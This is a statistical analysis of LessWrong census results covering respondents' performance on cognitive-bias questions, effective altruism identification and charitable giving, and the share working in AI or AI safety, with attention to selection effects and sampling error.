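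Dan predicted that if LessWrong users reason well, they would show less bias than other groups, and the most involved users would show the least. To measure involvement, he combined karma, years in the community, meetup attendance, how people used the site and how much of the Sequences they had read. He then compared the most involved third of users with the least involved third.

| Question | Original study | All respondents | Least involved third | Most involved third |
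|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage puzzle, correct | 13% | 46% | 31% | 58% |
| Chose $75 later over $55 now | about 47% | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| Hospital problem, correct | 22% | 84% | 75% | 93% |
| Migraine drugs, chose drug A | – | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| Redwood height, pull of a random number | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The redwood figures cover only Americans, because the question used feet.

In the marriage puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say there isn't enough information, since they aren't told whether Anne is married.

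Some readers who got this wrong blamed the word "unmarried", which might not cover someone divorced or widowed. The Dutch statistics office does use the equivalent word only for people who have never married. But one of them admitted that they had probably thought of this excuse afterwards, and that they had never considered the married and unmarried cases separately.

The hospital problem tests whether people understand that small samples vary more than large ones. One hospital has about 45 births a day and another has about 15, and people must say which has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies are girls. The correct answer is the smaller hospital. With exactly 15 births a day and even odds of a girl, this would happen on about 55 days a year, compared with about 25 at the larger hospital. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the problem in 1974, most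 of their participants thought the two hospitals would have about the same number.

The money question offered $55 today or $75 in 60 days. Waiting earns 36% in two months, which would compound to more than 500% over a year, so taking the $55 suggests extreme impatience. One reader objected that an extra $20 wasn't worth the trouble of keeping track of the payment. If that were the main reason for taking the $55, richer respondents should have taken it more often, but only 5.0% of the richest fifth did, compared with 8.4% of the poorest fifth.

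### Two questions that are harder to interpret

The migraine question was meant to test the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes the option it resembles look better. Respondents had to choose a drug for a poor patient who has 100 migraines a year. Drug A cuts these to 30 and costs $350 a year, drug B cuts them to 50 for $100, and drug C cuts them to 60, also for $100. Drug C is worse than B, so its presence should make biased people more likely to choose B.

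A proper test would compare the choices of people who saw all three options with those of a control group that saw only A and B, which Dan didn't have. He assumed that anyone who chose B was somewhat more likely to have fallen for the decoy, but people could choose it for other reasons. Several readers chose B because it costs less per migraine prevented, at $2 compared with $5 for A. But A costs $250 more than B and prevents 20 more migraines, so the relevant figure is $12.50 for each additional three-hour migraine prevented.

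Whether that is worth paying depends on the patient's income. A South African reader pointed out that $350 could be 16% of a year's salary in some areas. The involved members may therefore have preferred A because they resisted the decoy, because they did the right calculation, or because they imagined a richer patient.

The last question tested anchoring, the tendency to give estimates closer to a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. Respondents got a random number from 0 to 999, said whether the tallest redwood was taller or shorter than that many feet, and then guessed its height. Among 578 Americans, guesses were on average 14 feet higher for each increase of 100 in the random number, a slope of 0.14, where zero would mean no anchoring.

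In the original experiment, one group saw an anchor of 180 feet and another saw 1,200 feet, and their average guesses were 282 and 844 feet. The slope was (844 − 282) / (1,200 − 180), or 0.55. But those participants didn't see anyone generate the number at random. In studies where the randomness was obvious, the slope was about 0.36 with a wheel of fortune and averaged 0.28 with the participants' own Social Security numbers. These studies are the fairer comparisons, although they involved different quantities.

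The respondents' slope has a standard error of about 0.05, so it is clearly above zero and probably below 0.28. The anchor therefore affected their guesses, but LessWrong users seem to have resisted it better than most people. They may also have recognised the test, since a random number followed by a request for an estimate is familiar to anyone who has read about anchoring. The most involved third of respondents were no more resistant than the least involved third.

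### Did they recognise the questions?

Familiarity is a problem for the other questions too. One respondent recognised the hospital problem from Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and couldn't tell whether they would have solved it otherwise. Another thought the marriage puzzle had already appeared on LessWrong. Dan had tried to choose biases that the site hadn't discussed in detail, but the form had no box for people who had seen a question before.

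Prior exposure is also a problem for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* presents new questions that far fewer online workers had already seen. New questions would also have made the LessWrong results more convincing, especially the 84% on the hospital problem.

The more involved members may also have tried harder. The survey wasn't timed, and people who care about the site may have spent longer answering it. One reader used the number of blank answers as a rough measure of effort. People who solved the marriage puzzle left 16.7 questions blank on average, and those who didn't left 17.7, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But someone can answer every question without thinking hard about any of them, so this check doesn't rule out a difference in effort.

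Getting one question right also only weakly predicts getting another right. If success on the marriage, money and hospital questions were unrelated, about 36% of respondents would have given the better answer to all three (0.46 × 0.92 × 0.84). If everyone who solved the hardest question had also got the other two right, the figure would have been 46%. It was actually 39%. The questions therefore seem to measure several fairly separate skills, and a good score on five of them doesn't establish that someone is rational in general.

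A good score also does not show that someone reasons well outside a test. One LessWrong user who had met many members in person found some of them impressively rational. The user found that others deceived themselves badly about their own lives, but thought they would still have done very well on the questions.

### The 2024 conjunction test

Screwtape tried a different kind of test in 2024, for the conjunction fallacy. This is the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is by itself. In the standard example, people read that Linda cares about racial equality and has protested against nuclear power. Many then think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

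People who see both versions often notice what is being tested, so Screwtape split respondents by whether they were born on an odd or even day of the month. One half gave separate probabilities for Donald Trump's tariffs and for spending cuts by DOGE, his incoming administration's cost-cutting project. The other half gave a single probability that both would happen.

The average was 36.4% for the tariffs, 23.1% for the cuts and 25.9% for both. The combined event came out 2.8 points more likely than the cuts alone, and Screwtape suspected the fallacy. But different people answered the two versions, and their averages would differ somewhat by chance. Both sets of answers had a standard deviation of 18.9 points, with 101 people in one set and 121 in the other, so the standard error of the gap is:

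√(18.9² / 101 + 18.9² / 121) ≈ 2.5 points

The gap is barely larger than its standard error. If the two true averages were equal, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in seven. Both medians were 20%. Reliably detecting a real gap of 2.8 points would take around 700 people in each half, and only the largest censuses could have provided that many.

Screwtape also looked at several groups separately. The row for people who hadn't read all the Sequences was calculated by subtracting the readers from the totals, and the gaps were calculated from the means before rounding.

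| Group | Cuts alone | Tariffs and cuts | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23.1% (101 people) | 25.9% (121) | +2.8 | 2.5 |
| Read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 22.7% (45) | 19.1% (48) | −3.6 | 3.5 |
| Everyone else | 23.5% (56) | 30.4% (73) | +6.9 | 3.5 |
| More than five years in the community | 17.1% (38) | 22.2% (59) | +5.2 | 3.4 |
| Attend meetups regularly | 31.4% (15) | 20.1% (22) | −11.4 | 7.2 |
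| Attended a full CFAR workshop | 13.6% (5) | 27.3% (10) | +13.7 | 8.0 |

People who had read the Sequences rated the combination less likely than the cuts alone, as they should, and Screwtape tentatively concluded that reading the Sequences helps. But the gap between their two ratings is also about the size of its standard error, so it doesn't establish that they avoided the fallacy.

The gap for readers of the Sequences differs from the gap for everyone else by 10.5 points, with a standard error of about 5. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in a hundred, but Screwtape again compared several groups without committing to any comparison beforehand, so this may be luck. The difference also doesn't fit well with the result for long-standing members, who were at least as prone to the apparent error as respondents in general. The Sequences discuss the conjunction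 fallacy by name, so the result for their readers is worth testing again on a larger sample.

A group can also pass this test while greatly overestimating the chance that both events happen. If the tariffs and the cuts were unrelated, that chance would be about 8% (36.4% × 23.1%). They were surely related, since both depended on Trump carrying out his plans, so the right figure was higher. But it could reach 23% only if the cuts were practically impossible without the tariffs. Even the Sequences readers' 19.1% looks high, although it passes the test.

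### Do their values add up?

The other new test in 2024 was about consistency. Suppose you would happily swap two bicycles for a laptop, two laptops for an old car, and two old cars for a bicycle, in either direction. Each swap may be reasonable by itself, but someone could trade you four laptops for eight bicycles, then two old cars for the laptops, and then one bicycle for the cars, leaving you seven bicycles short. Philosophers call a set of trades or bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

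Screwtape hid a similar loop among four questions in different parts of the survey. The median respondent said access to LessWrong was worth $5 a month and that they would pay $20,000 for five extra IQ points. They would accept losing 0.65 IQ points to use chatbots for a year, and they valued a month of LessWrong at 0.9 months of chatbots.

If five IQ points are worth $20,000, one point is worth $4,000. A year of chatbots is then worth 0.65 × $4,000 = $2,600, or about $217 a month. A month of LessWrong should be worth nine tenths of that, or $195, which is 39 times the $5 that the median respondent gave directly.

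The medians of four separate questions may not describe any one person, so Screwtape also did the calculation for each of the 73 people who answered all four. The median person's values were off by a factor of 33. A quarter of people were off by a factor of 8 or less, another quarter by 167 or more, and the most consistent person by 1.33. One respondent declined to answer the last question after noticing that their earlier answers were wildly inconsistent.

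Involvement in the community made no clear difference. The median factor was 38 for the 36 people who had read the Sequences, 21 for the 36 with more than five years in the community, and 20 for the eight who had attended a full CFAR workshop. CFAR teaches a technique for this kind of problem, called Units of Exchange. Those who had attended were somewhat more likely to say they were very comfortable with the technique (4 of 14, compared with 32 of 169 who had never attended a class). With so few people and such widely varying answers, none of these differences means much.

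Screwtape and several readers raised objections to the test. The most obvious is that a dollar isn't always worth the same. Someone who has just paid $20,000 will feel the loss of the next dollar more than someone who has paid $5. Likewise, the first IQ point may be worth more than the fifth.

These objections are correct, but they don't clear the respondents of error. If each additional dollar is harder to give up than the last, people who would pay $20,000 for the five IQ points must value them at more than 20,000 of the dollars they spend on a subscription. If each extra IQ point is worth less than the one before, losing a point matters more than the $4,000 average suggests. Both corrections raise the implied value of chatbots, and therefore of LessWrong, above $195.

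The wording is a better excuse, because Screwtape asked people to imagine LessWrong as a subscription, "like a newspaper or a software fee", which invites them to name a normal price for a website. People routinely pay far less for things than the most they would be willing to pay. One respondent rated LessWrong at 100 times the value of chatbots but said they wouldn't pay 100 times their current chatbot bill. Hardly anyone has a clear sense of what 0.65 of an IQ point feels like, either, and a small error in that estimate multiplies through the whole loop.

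Nobody outside the community answered the same questions, so a factor of 33 could be better or worse than normal. That factor shows that many respondents hadn't connected their answers, although the questions were far apart and Screwtape had disguised the link.

Screwtape tried again with more uniform wording in *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025). The new questions asked people to trade sports cars against things such as month-long holidays and human lives. In the comments, respondents asked which sports car they should imagine, and whether someone who loves their job would want a month off at all. Screwtape replied that people could picture any car, as long as they kept to the same one. That is right for a test of consistency, but someone who won't trade any number of lives for a car gives a clear answer with no exchange rate to check against their other answers. No results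 had appeared by June 2026.

### Training or selection?

The 2012 results are the best evidence that LessWrong users avoid some common errors, but they don't show whether the site taught users to avoid them. The site may attract people who already reason well, or it may teach users to recognise the standard tests without changing how they think elsewhere.

Selection probably explains much of the respondents' advantage, since even the least involved third did far better than the students in the original studies. On the hospital problem, the least involved third scored 75%, compared with 22% in the original study. That 53-point difference makes up most of the 71-point gap between the original participants and the most involved members. On the marriage puzzle, the corresponding difference was only 18 of 45 points, so learning may explain more of that gap. The least involved third weren't complete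 newcomers, though, and many had read at least some of the Sequences.

The relationship with reading was fairly steady. Dan scored each person by how often they chose the less biased answer to the first four questions:

| How much of the Sequences they had read | Average score | People |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 75% | 302 |
| About three quarters | 70% | 186 |
| About half | 67% | 156 |
| About a quarter | 64% | 137 |
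| Less than a quarter | 64% | 210 |
| Knew of them but had never looked | 62% | 19 |
| Had never heard of them | 57% | 89 |

This could be because reading the essays improves people's reasoning, or because people who enjoy this kind of problem are more likely to finish the essays, which run to several thousand pages.

Dan used respondents' reported IQs and admission test scores to check whether intelligence could explain the pattern. Accounting for intelligence made little difference, shrinking the gap between the most and least involved from 27 points to 24 on the marriage puzzle and from 18 to 16 on the hospital problem. He also estimated that a LessWrong user with an IQ of 100 would still score above the original studies' results.

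The first check is useful but incomplete, because a rough measure of intelligence removes only part of its influence, and the check doesn't account for other traits such as patience or training in statistics. The estimate for an IQ of 100 is much weaker, because the average reported IQ that year was about 139 and Dan had to extend the trend far below nearly all the scores in the data.

The anchoring result is also weak evidence against training as an explanation. More involved respondents did better on questions like the hospital problem, whose answer can be learned by reading about it, but not on the anchoring question, where even someone who has read about anchoring still has to guess the height of a tree. This is only one question, but the pattern is what we would expect if members had learned the answers to particular puzzles more than a general resistance to bias.

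When a reader raised the problem of selection in the comments on the 2024 census results, Screwtape illustrated it with a push-up club. Its members can probably do more push-ups than other people, but people who like push-ups are also more likely to join and stay. Screwtape added a warning to the results and asked for suggestions, saying it isn't realistic to pay strangers to spend six years on LessWrong.

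A shorter experiment would still help. Researchers could recruit people who have never heard of the site, pay a randomly chosen half to read a few dozen of the essays and the other half to read something else, and then give everyone unfamiliar problems. In 2012, the success rate on one puzzle was 46% for respondents overall and 58% for the most involved third. If the two groups in the experiment had those same success rates, about 270 people in each would be enough for a good chance of detecting the difference.

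## How many are effective altruists, and how much do they give?

In the 2023 and 2024 censuses, about a quarter of respondents said they belonged to the effective altruism (EA) community, and about another third answered "sorta". Most respondents gave little to charity. The median gift over the past year was $100 in the 2023 census and $300 in the 2024 census, though a few respondents gave tens of thousands of dollars or more.

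### The label since 2013

Alexander first asked respondents whether they were effective altruists in 2013. The percentages below are of the people who answered the question.

| Survey | Yes | Sorta | No | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2013 | 34.6% | – | 65.4% | 1,351 |
| LessWrong 2014 | 35.8% | – | 64.2% | 1,180 |
| LessWrong 2023 | 28.2% | 34.7% | 37.1% | 542 |
| LessWrong 2024 | 26.0% | 30.6% | 43.4% | 265 |
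| ACX 2025 | 11.9% | 33.5% | 54.7% | 5,530 |

Alexander published lower figures for the first two years, 28.6% and 28.1%, because his totals included people who had skipped the question. Their similarity to the 2023 figure of 28.2% is a coincidence and doesn't show that nothing changed in ten years. Alexander's form offered only yes and no, while Screwtape's also offers "sorta", which a third of respondents choose.

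Effective altruists were 28% of the 2023 respondents, or 63% if we count those who answered "sorta". To compare 2023 with 2014, we would need to know how the "sorta" group would have answered a yes-or-no question. If a little over a fifth of them had said yes, the share would have been the same in both years.

The wording of the question has also changed. Alexander asked whether people identified as effective altruists. *2014 Survey Results* separately reports that 16% of those who answered took part in the EA community, less than half the share who identified as effective altruists. Screwtape asks whether people consider themselves members of the community, which seems to fall between identifying as an effective altruist and taking part.

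The 2023 census also had a seven-point scale for how strongly people identified as effective altruists. About 44% chose 5 or higher, and 20% chose 6 or 7. Respondents identified more strongly as rationalists, with 78% choosing 5 or higher on the same scale.

Counting "sorta" answers also changes comparisons between communities. If only "yes" counts, LessWrong respondents in 2024 were more than twice as likely as ACX readers to be effective altruists (26% against 12%). If "sorta" counts too, they were only about a quarter more likely (57% against 45%). Among ACX readers, 12.7% said yes to being a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, about the same as the share who said yes to effective altruism.

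Few people seem to reach LessWrong through effective altruism. An EA site had referred 4% of respondents to the 2023 survey and 5% in 2024. All but one of the 21 people in the 2023 group had been in the community for five years or less, so the route is fairly new.

### Did the FTX collapse matter?

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors and best-known supporters, so some people may have stopped calling themselves effective altruists afterwards.

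The census is badly timed for testing this. There was no large census between 2016 and the collapse, and even the "2022" census opened more than two months after it. The figures for 2014 and 2023 are therefore consistent with identification with effective altruism having risen until 2022 and then fallen back.

The share saying "no" rose from 37% in 2023 to 43% in 2024. Even if opinion hadn't changed, two random samples of this size would differ by at least that much about one time in eleven, and the 2024 census also reached a different mix of people. The FTX scandal is unlikely to have caused the rise, because it was already a year old when the 2023 census opened.

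### How a few people make the mean

| Census | Mean gift | Median gift | Upper quartile | Median income | People who gave a gift figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $1,181 | $50 | $400 | $37,000 | 1,231 |
| 2014 | $1,997 | $100 | $800 | $30,800 | 1,009 |
| 2023 | $10,733 | $100 | $2,000 | $60,000 | 298 |
| 2024 | $7,085 | $300 | $5,000 | $65,000 | 160 |

The lower quartile was $0 every time, so at least a quarter of those who answered had given nothing.

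In 2023 the mean donation was over a hundred times the median, mostly because of very few people. The published figures imply that the largest donor reported giving between about $1.27 million and $2.02 million. The 298 respondents gave about $3.2 million in total, and the mean and standard deviation ($116,676) imply that the squares of their donations add up to about 4.08 trillion. The largest donation can't be more than the square root of that sum, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit is the sum of the squares divided by the total donated, because the square of each donation is at most that donation multiplied by the largest one.

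One person reported giving between $1.3 million and $2 million, or at least 40% of the total. Without that answer, the mean would have been between $4,000 and $6,500. The answer could reflect a real gift from someone very rich, a typing error or a joke.

The 2024 answers look more believable, but the donations they report are also very unequal. Of the 160 people who answered, 113 gave $2,500 or less, while 17 gave more than $15,000. Even if everyone else gave the most that their bracket and the median allow, those 17 would still have given about 70% of the money.

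The mean is still the right figure for a charity that wants to know how much money a community gives, as long as the big gifts are real, but it is almost useless for describing the typical member. The upper quartile, the amount that the most generous quarter of respondents meet or exceed, rose from $400 in 2013 to $5,000 in 2024, while the median income less than doubled. Some of that increase must come from respondents being older and fewer of them being students.

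### Are effective altruists hypocrites?

The best analysis of who gives came out of an argument on Tumblr. In *Portrait of EAs I know*, a critic called su3su2u1 described people who had spent several hundred hours in 2013 arguing about the most effective way to donate, and then donated $200. Asked about the sample size, the critic admitted it was "just a few", but added that the median gift among effective altruists in the LessWrong survey was zero. Someone who ran a student EA club was disgusted, and replied that many of the club's members were in debt and skipping meals.

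Alexander defended them by citing his own case. He was giving 10% of his salary as a trainee doctor, about $5,000 a year, and hoped to give perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 once he was fully qualified. Five years earlier, he would have written enthusiastically about giving but reported $0 on the survey.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and LessWrong user, tested both claims in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014* (2015). Gwern combined the public data from the two censuses and dropped anyone in the second who had taken an earlier census, which left 2,253 people. Their median age was 25, their median income was $33,000, and 40% were students.

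The median gift was $100 among effective altruists and $42.50 among everyone else. The critic's figure of zero was wrong. A difference this large between the two groups would almost never arise by chance, according to a test that compares the ranking of the gifts so that a few huge ones can't decide the result.

It isn't clear where the zero came from. In *LW survey*, the LessWrong discussion of the analysis, Gwern suggested that the critic might have counted blank answers as zero. That would give a median of zero for respondents as a whole, but probably not for effective altruists. About 12% of effective altruists left the question blank in 2013. If they were more generous than average, fewer than 36% of the rest gave nothing, so blanks and zeros together would make up less than half of their answers. The 2013 results also include a median of $0 for gifts to MIRI and CFAR, so the critic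 may have read the wrong line.

Next, Gwern estimated the effect of the label separately from those of age and income. Because gifts are so unequal, the regression used their logarithms, after adding $1 to each gift since zero has no logarithm. In the simplest version, which had complete answers from only 347 people:

- Being an effective altruist multiplied the expected gift by about 3.6.
- Each extra year of age multiplied it by 1.10, or about 2.6 over ten years.
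- Doubling someone's income multiplied it by 1.25.

The estimate of 3.6 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 7.4. All the factors together explained only a quarter of the variation in giving.

Several readers objected to the added dollar, which matters more than Gwern first thought. With $1 added, going from $0 to $100 counts as much as going from $100 to $10,200, so the regression mostly measures whether people give at all. With $100 added, going from $0 to $100 counts only as much as going from $100 to $300. One reader reran a fuller version of the model with different amounts. The coefficient for effective altruism fell from about 1.8 with $1 to 1.0 with $100 and 0.5 with $1,000, which correspond to multipliers of roughly 6, 2.7 and 1.6. The effect was clearly above zero each time, so its direction is reliable, but its size depends too much on the amount added for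 "three times as generous" to be treated as a measurement.

Another reader avoided the problem by plotting donations separately for four age groups. In every group, effective altruists were more likely to have given something, and their donations tended to be larger.

The data support Alexander's defence fairly well. Older and richer respondents did give more, and most of the sample was young and not very rich. But the regression compares people of different ages at one time, so it can't show that the students of 2014 went on to give more. Gwern also had data on hardly any older effective altruists, and worried that identifying as one might only make people start giving earlier. If someone gives $60 at age 20 instead of $20, but would have given $50,000 at age 50 either way, effective altruism hasn't achieved much.

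The readers also disagreed about what would count as hypocrisy. Gwern cared about the total donated, since effective altruists themselves say that what matters is how much good the money does. A reader replied that on this view, a group in which one person gives $1 million and 99 give nothing is less hypocritical than a group of 100 who each give $100. I think the reader is right, because hypocrisy is a charge against individuals, and 99 people who preach giving but don't give are hypocrites however much the hundredth gives. The total shows whether the movement raises money, which is a separate and probably more important question.

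### Does the label cause the giving?

In the 2013 census, effective altruists gave an average of $2,503 and everyone else gave $523. As a share of income, the averages were 3.5% and 1%. (The shares need some caution. Alexander reported that 602 people had given 0% of their income, although only 450 people in a larger group had given nothing. Perhaps very small percentages were rounded down.)

These gaps don't show that effective altruism makes people generous, since generous people may be drawn to it. People can also decide whether to call themselves effective altruists based on whether they give. One respondent in 2013 was unsure whether to identify as one, remembered not having donated anything in the past year, and decided against it. If many people reason this way, effective altruists will report larger gifts even if the movement has never persuaded anyone to give.

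Alexander looked for signs that effective altruists were kinder in general and found little. About 51% had given blood, compared with 47% of other respondents. He also offered a prize draw in which people could cooperate, which raised the prize, or defect, which lowered it but improved their own chance of winning. About 73% of effective altruists cooperated, compared with 70% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The gap between the two groups seems fairly specific to donating money.

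Ethical theory appears to matter even less. In *LessWrong Survey Results* (2012), Peter Wildeford used that year's census to check whether consequentialists donate more than deontologists and whether virtue ethicists are more often vegetarian. The theory people endorsed seemed to have little effect on what they reported doing. This fits the idea that "consequentialist" describes only a person's opinion, while "effective altruist" also describes their behaviour.

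But the test was weak, as readers pointed out, because the census has so few deontologists. In 2013 they were 77 of 1,636 respondents. If three quarters of them reported their gifts, and those gifts varied as much as everyone else's, the standard error of their average would be about $800. The average for all respondents was $1,181, so deontologists could have given twice as much as other people on average without anyone being able to tell.

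All these figures also rely on people's memory and honesty, and no census has checked the answers against receipts. Respondents may round their gifts up to look better, and effective altruists have more reason to do this, since giving is part of how they see themselves. But a reader of Gwern's graphs thought that effective altruists reported exact amounts more often, as if they had looked them up, while other people's answers clustered at round numbers. If those round numbers were overestimates, the true gap between the two groups would be larger than the reported one.

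### What the EA Survey adds

Effective altruists have had their own survey since May 2014, when a team from two small organisations, .impact and Charity Science, launched it (*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*). The research group Rethink Priorities now runs it, according to EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Survey*.

Respondents to the first EA Survey gave a median of $450 in 2013, far more than the $100 that Gwern found for effective altruists on LessWrong at about the same time. The most likely reason is that the two surveys reached different people. Someone who takes a survey for effective altruists is probably active in the movement, while most LessWrong users who identified as effective altruists in 2014 took no part in the EA community.

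The samples also overlap. Respondents to one later edition of the EA Survey found it through Facebook, local groups, newsletters, and the rationalist sites Slate Star Codex and LessWrong. The share of rationalists among respondents therefore depends partly on which sites publicise the survey, and can change from year to year even if the movement hasn't.

A few large donors dominate these results as well. Huw Thomas reported a mean donation of $9,510 and a median of $655 for 2016, up from a mean of $6,498 and a median of $250 for 2015. In 2016, 57% of the money came from 405 people who planned to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary.

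Missing answers make the share of effective altruists who give uncertain. In the 2020 survey, according to Rethink Priorities' *Donations*, 55.5% of respondents reported a gift in 2019, 13.7% said they had given nothing and 30.8% didn't answer. The share who gave is 80% among those who answered, but only 55.5% of all respondents if everyone who left a blank gave nothing. On LessWrong in 2013, 64% of those who answered had given something. Nonresponse is even higher in the census, where 43% of the 2024 respondents left the gift question blank.

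### Gifts to the community's own causes

In 2013 and 2014, Alexander also asked how much people had given to MIRI and CFAR. He reported donations to the two organizations together, so the figures don't show how much went to MIRI's work on AI risk alone.

| Average gift | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| All charity | $1,181 | $1,997 |
| MIRI and CFAR | $307 | $512 |
| Other organisations working on existential risk | $6 | $63 |

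About a quarter of all the money went to MIRI and CFAR in both years, if people included these gifts in their totals. At least three quarters of respondents gave them nothing. Effective altruists gave them an average of $800 in 2013, compared with $53 from everyone else, and supplied nearly nine tenths of the money given to the two organisations. The movement was better known at the time for fighting global poverty, so this is a large share to give to two small organisations with close ties to LessWrong. It probably reflects which effective altruists read the site more than the movement as a whole.

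The 2023 and 2024 results give only total donations, so they can't show whether gifts to AI safety have grown along with concern about AI. The nearest recent figure is for Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. In 2024, 13% of those who answered had given it "a little bit" at some point, 5% had given a significant amount, and 82% had never given.

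## How many work in AI or AI safety?

In the 2023 and 2024 censuses, about 15% of respondents gave AI as their field of work or study. The censuses don't show how many of them work on AI safety, because the form has a single category for people trying to make AI safe and people trying to make it more capable. Grantmakers have surveyed people who work on AI and other catastrophic risks about what led them to that work. In 2023, 11% of respondents to that survey named Yudkowsky's writing among their four main influences.

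### Fields of work and study

Respondents to the census choose one field from a list, and anyone who works in several is asked to pick the most important.

| Field of work or study | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers (practical) | 183 (34.8%) | 98 (36.7%) |
| Computers (AI) | 82 (15.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Computers (other academic) | 32 (6.1%) | 15 (5.6%) |
| Mathematics | 29 (5.5%) | 16 (6.0%) |
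| Engineering | 29 (5.5%) | 11 (4.1%) |
| Finance and economics | 22 (4.2%) | 17 (6.4%) |
| Everyone who answered | 526 | 267 |

"Practical" covers programming and IT. *2022 Survey Results* shows a similar pattern, with 64 people (36.0%) in practical computing and 32 (18.0%) in AI. The difference between 18.0% and 15.4% could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

The AI category didn't grow over these two years, which is a little surprising because the industry was booming. The boundary between AI work and practical computer work may have moved. Screwtape, who reuses the fields from earlier surveys, remarked in the 2024 results that the first must at some point turn into the second, and that this had probably already happened. A programmer who builds a customer-service product on top of a language model could reasonably choose either category.

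The AI category also includes students, who made up 19% of respondents in 2024. If they were as likely as everyone else to choose AI, about eight of the 41 people in that category were still studying it.

Some safety workers must be in other categories. Someone who studies AI regulation may choose law, someone who works on alignment theory may choose mathematics, and someone who runs a safety organisation's office may choose business. The share of respondents who work on safety could therefore be higher or lower than 15.4%.

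A separate question about type of employment is little help in estimating how many respondents work in AI safety. Many AI safety organisations are non-profits, but so are most other charities, and some safety researchers work for profit-making companies such as Google DeepMind. The share of respondents in non-profit work rose from 6.6% in 2023 to 9.8% in 2024, but the rise is small enough to be chance.

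### Closer indicators

Three other questions in the 2024 census come closer to the subject, though none of them asks whether people work on AI safety.

In 2024, 62 respondents (23.8%) said they were members of the AI alignment community, 75 (28.8%) said "sorta" and 123 (47.3%) said no. The 2023 form hadn't listed this community, but enough people wrote in "AI safety" to surprise Screwtape, who hadn't thought of it as a community but then reflected that the field was small enough to be a bit like one.

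Belonging to the alignment community doesn't necessarily mean working in AI safety. A software engineer who reads alignment papers in the evening and goes to the occasional talk might well say they belong. Only 41 respondents gave AI as their field, so even if all 41 belonged to the alignment community, at least 21 of its 62 members did not choose AI as their field. Some of those 21 may do safety work under another heading, but probably not all of them. Some people who work on safety may also not feel part of any community.

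The census also asks whether people have ever got a job or found an employee through the LessWrong community. In 2024, 22 people (8.2%) had done so once and 12 (4.5%) repeatedly, a total of 12.7%. Another 17 (6.3%) answered "maybe", because the community was one of several factors or they weren't sure.

That is a lot for an internet forum, but the question covers any job at any time. A web developer hired by a friend from a meetup in 2013 counts as much as a researcher who joined a safety organisation last year. The question also combines employers with employees. A founder who hired ten people through LessWrong counts as one "yes, repeatedly", and those ten people may not all have taken the census.

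The last indicator is a pair of questions named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who liked to ask his colleagues what the most important problem in their field was and why they weren't working on it. The instructions were to write "I am" if you were already working on it, and about 45% of those who answered the second question said they were. Screwtape had expected far fewer. Many respondents named AI alignment as the problem, but the 45% covers every field, so it would also include a doctor working on antibiotic resistance.

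The Hamming figure is probably too high for respondents as a whole, because people who work on what they consider the most important problem have an easy, flattering answer to give, while others have to explain themselves or leave the question blank. Screwtape didn't publish the number of answers, so it isn't clear how many people the 45% represents.

As a rough guess, about 10% of respondents worked on AI safety. This assumes that half of the 41 people in AI did, along with about six people in other fields. Figures of 5% or 15% would fit the published results equally well. Anyone with the public file could narrow this down by checking which members of the alignment community gave AI as their field, and which of them named alignment as the problem they were working on.

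### How people in the field say they got there

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy ran a survey between September and November 2020 to find out what had brought people into work on the long-term future, including risks from AI. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whom its staff or their advisers knew and expected to do a lot of good in their careers, and that only invited people could take part. The survey had 217 respondents. Open Philanthropy had estimated that the form would take two hours, but guessed afterwards that three was more typical.

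Respondents first described in their own words what had most increased the good they expected to do, and picked the four most important factors, which could be anything, including "my mom". They then rated a list of 34 organisations, authors and meeting places, from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". Open Philanthropy scored the strongest help as 10 points, ordinary help as 3 and slight help as 1, and used the same numbers with a minus sign for hindrance.

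On every measure of influence that Open Philanthropy used, the top group included Yudkowsky's writing, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, local and university effective altruism groups, and the works of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. LessWrong and CFAR were in the next group, which did well on some measures and worse on others. The form counted LessWrong separately from Yudkowsky's essays, although most of the essays are on the site, so the two results together understate LessWrong's influence as a place to read.

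No single influence got more than 10% of the points. The rationalist items on the list drew more negative reactions than the others, even where their net effect was strongly positive. The survey would have missed most people whom rationalists had put off the field entirely, because they were unlikely to work in it and be invited.

The rankings of influences depended heavily on how the survey asked about them. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw it on a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they named influences unprompted. It ran the survey, could see who gave which answers, and funded several of the other organisations on the list. Rose's team recommended largely ignoring its high ranking. Being listed could also have raised the scores of other familiar names, including the rationalist ones.

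Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by one of its staff, gives the results for 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff of technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Each listed four main influences on their career without seeing any suggestions.

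| Influence | People | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

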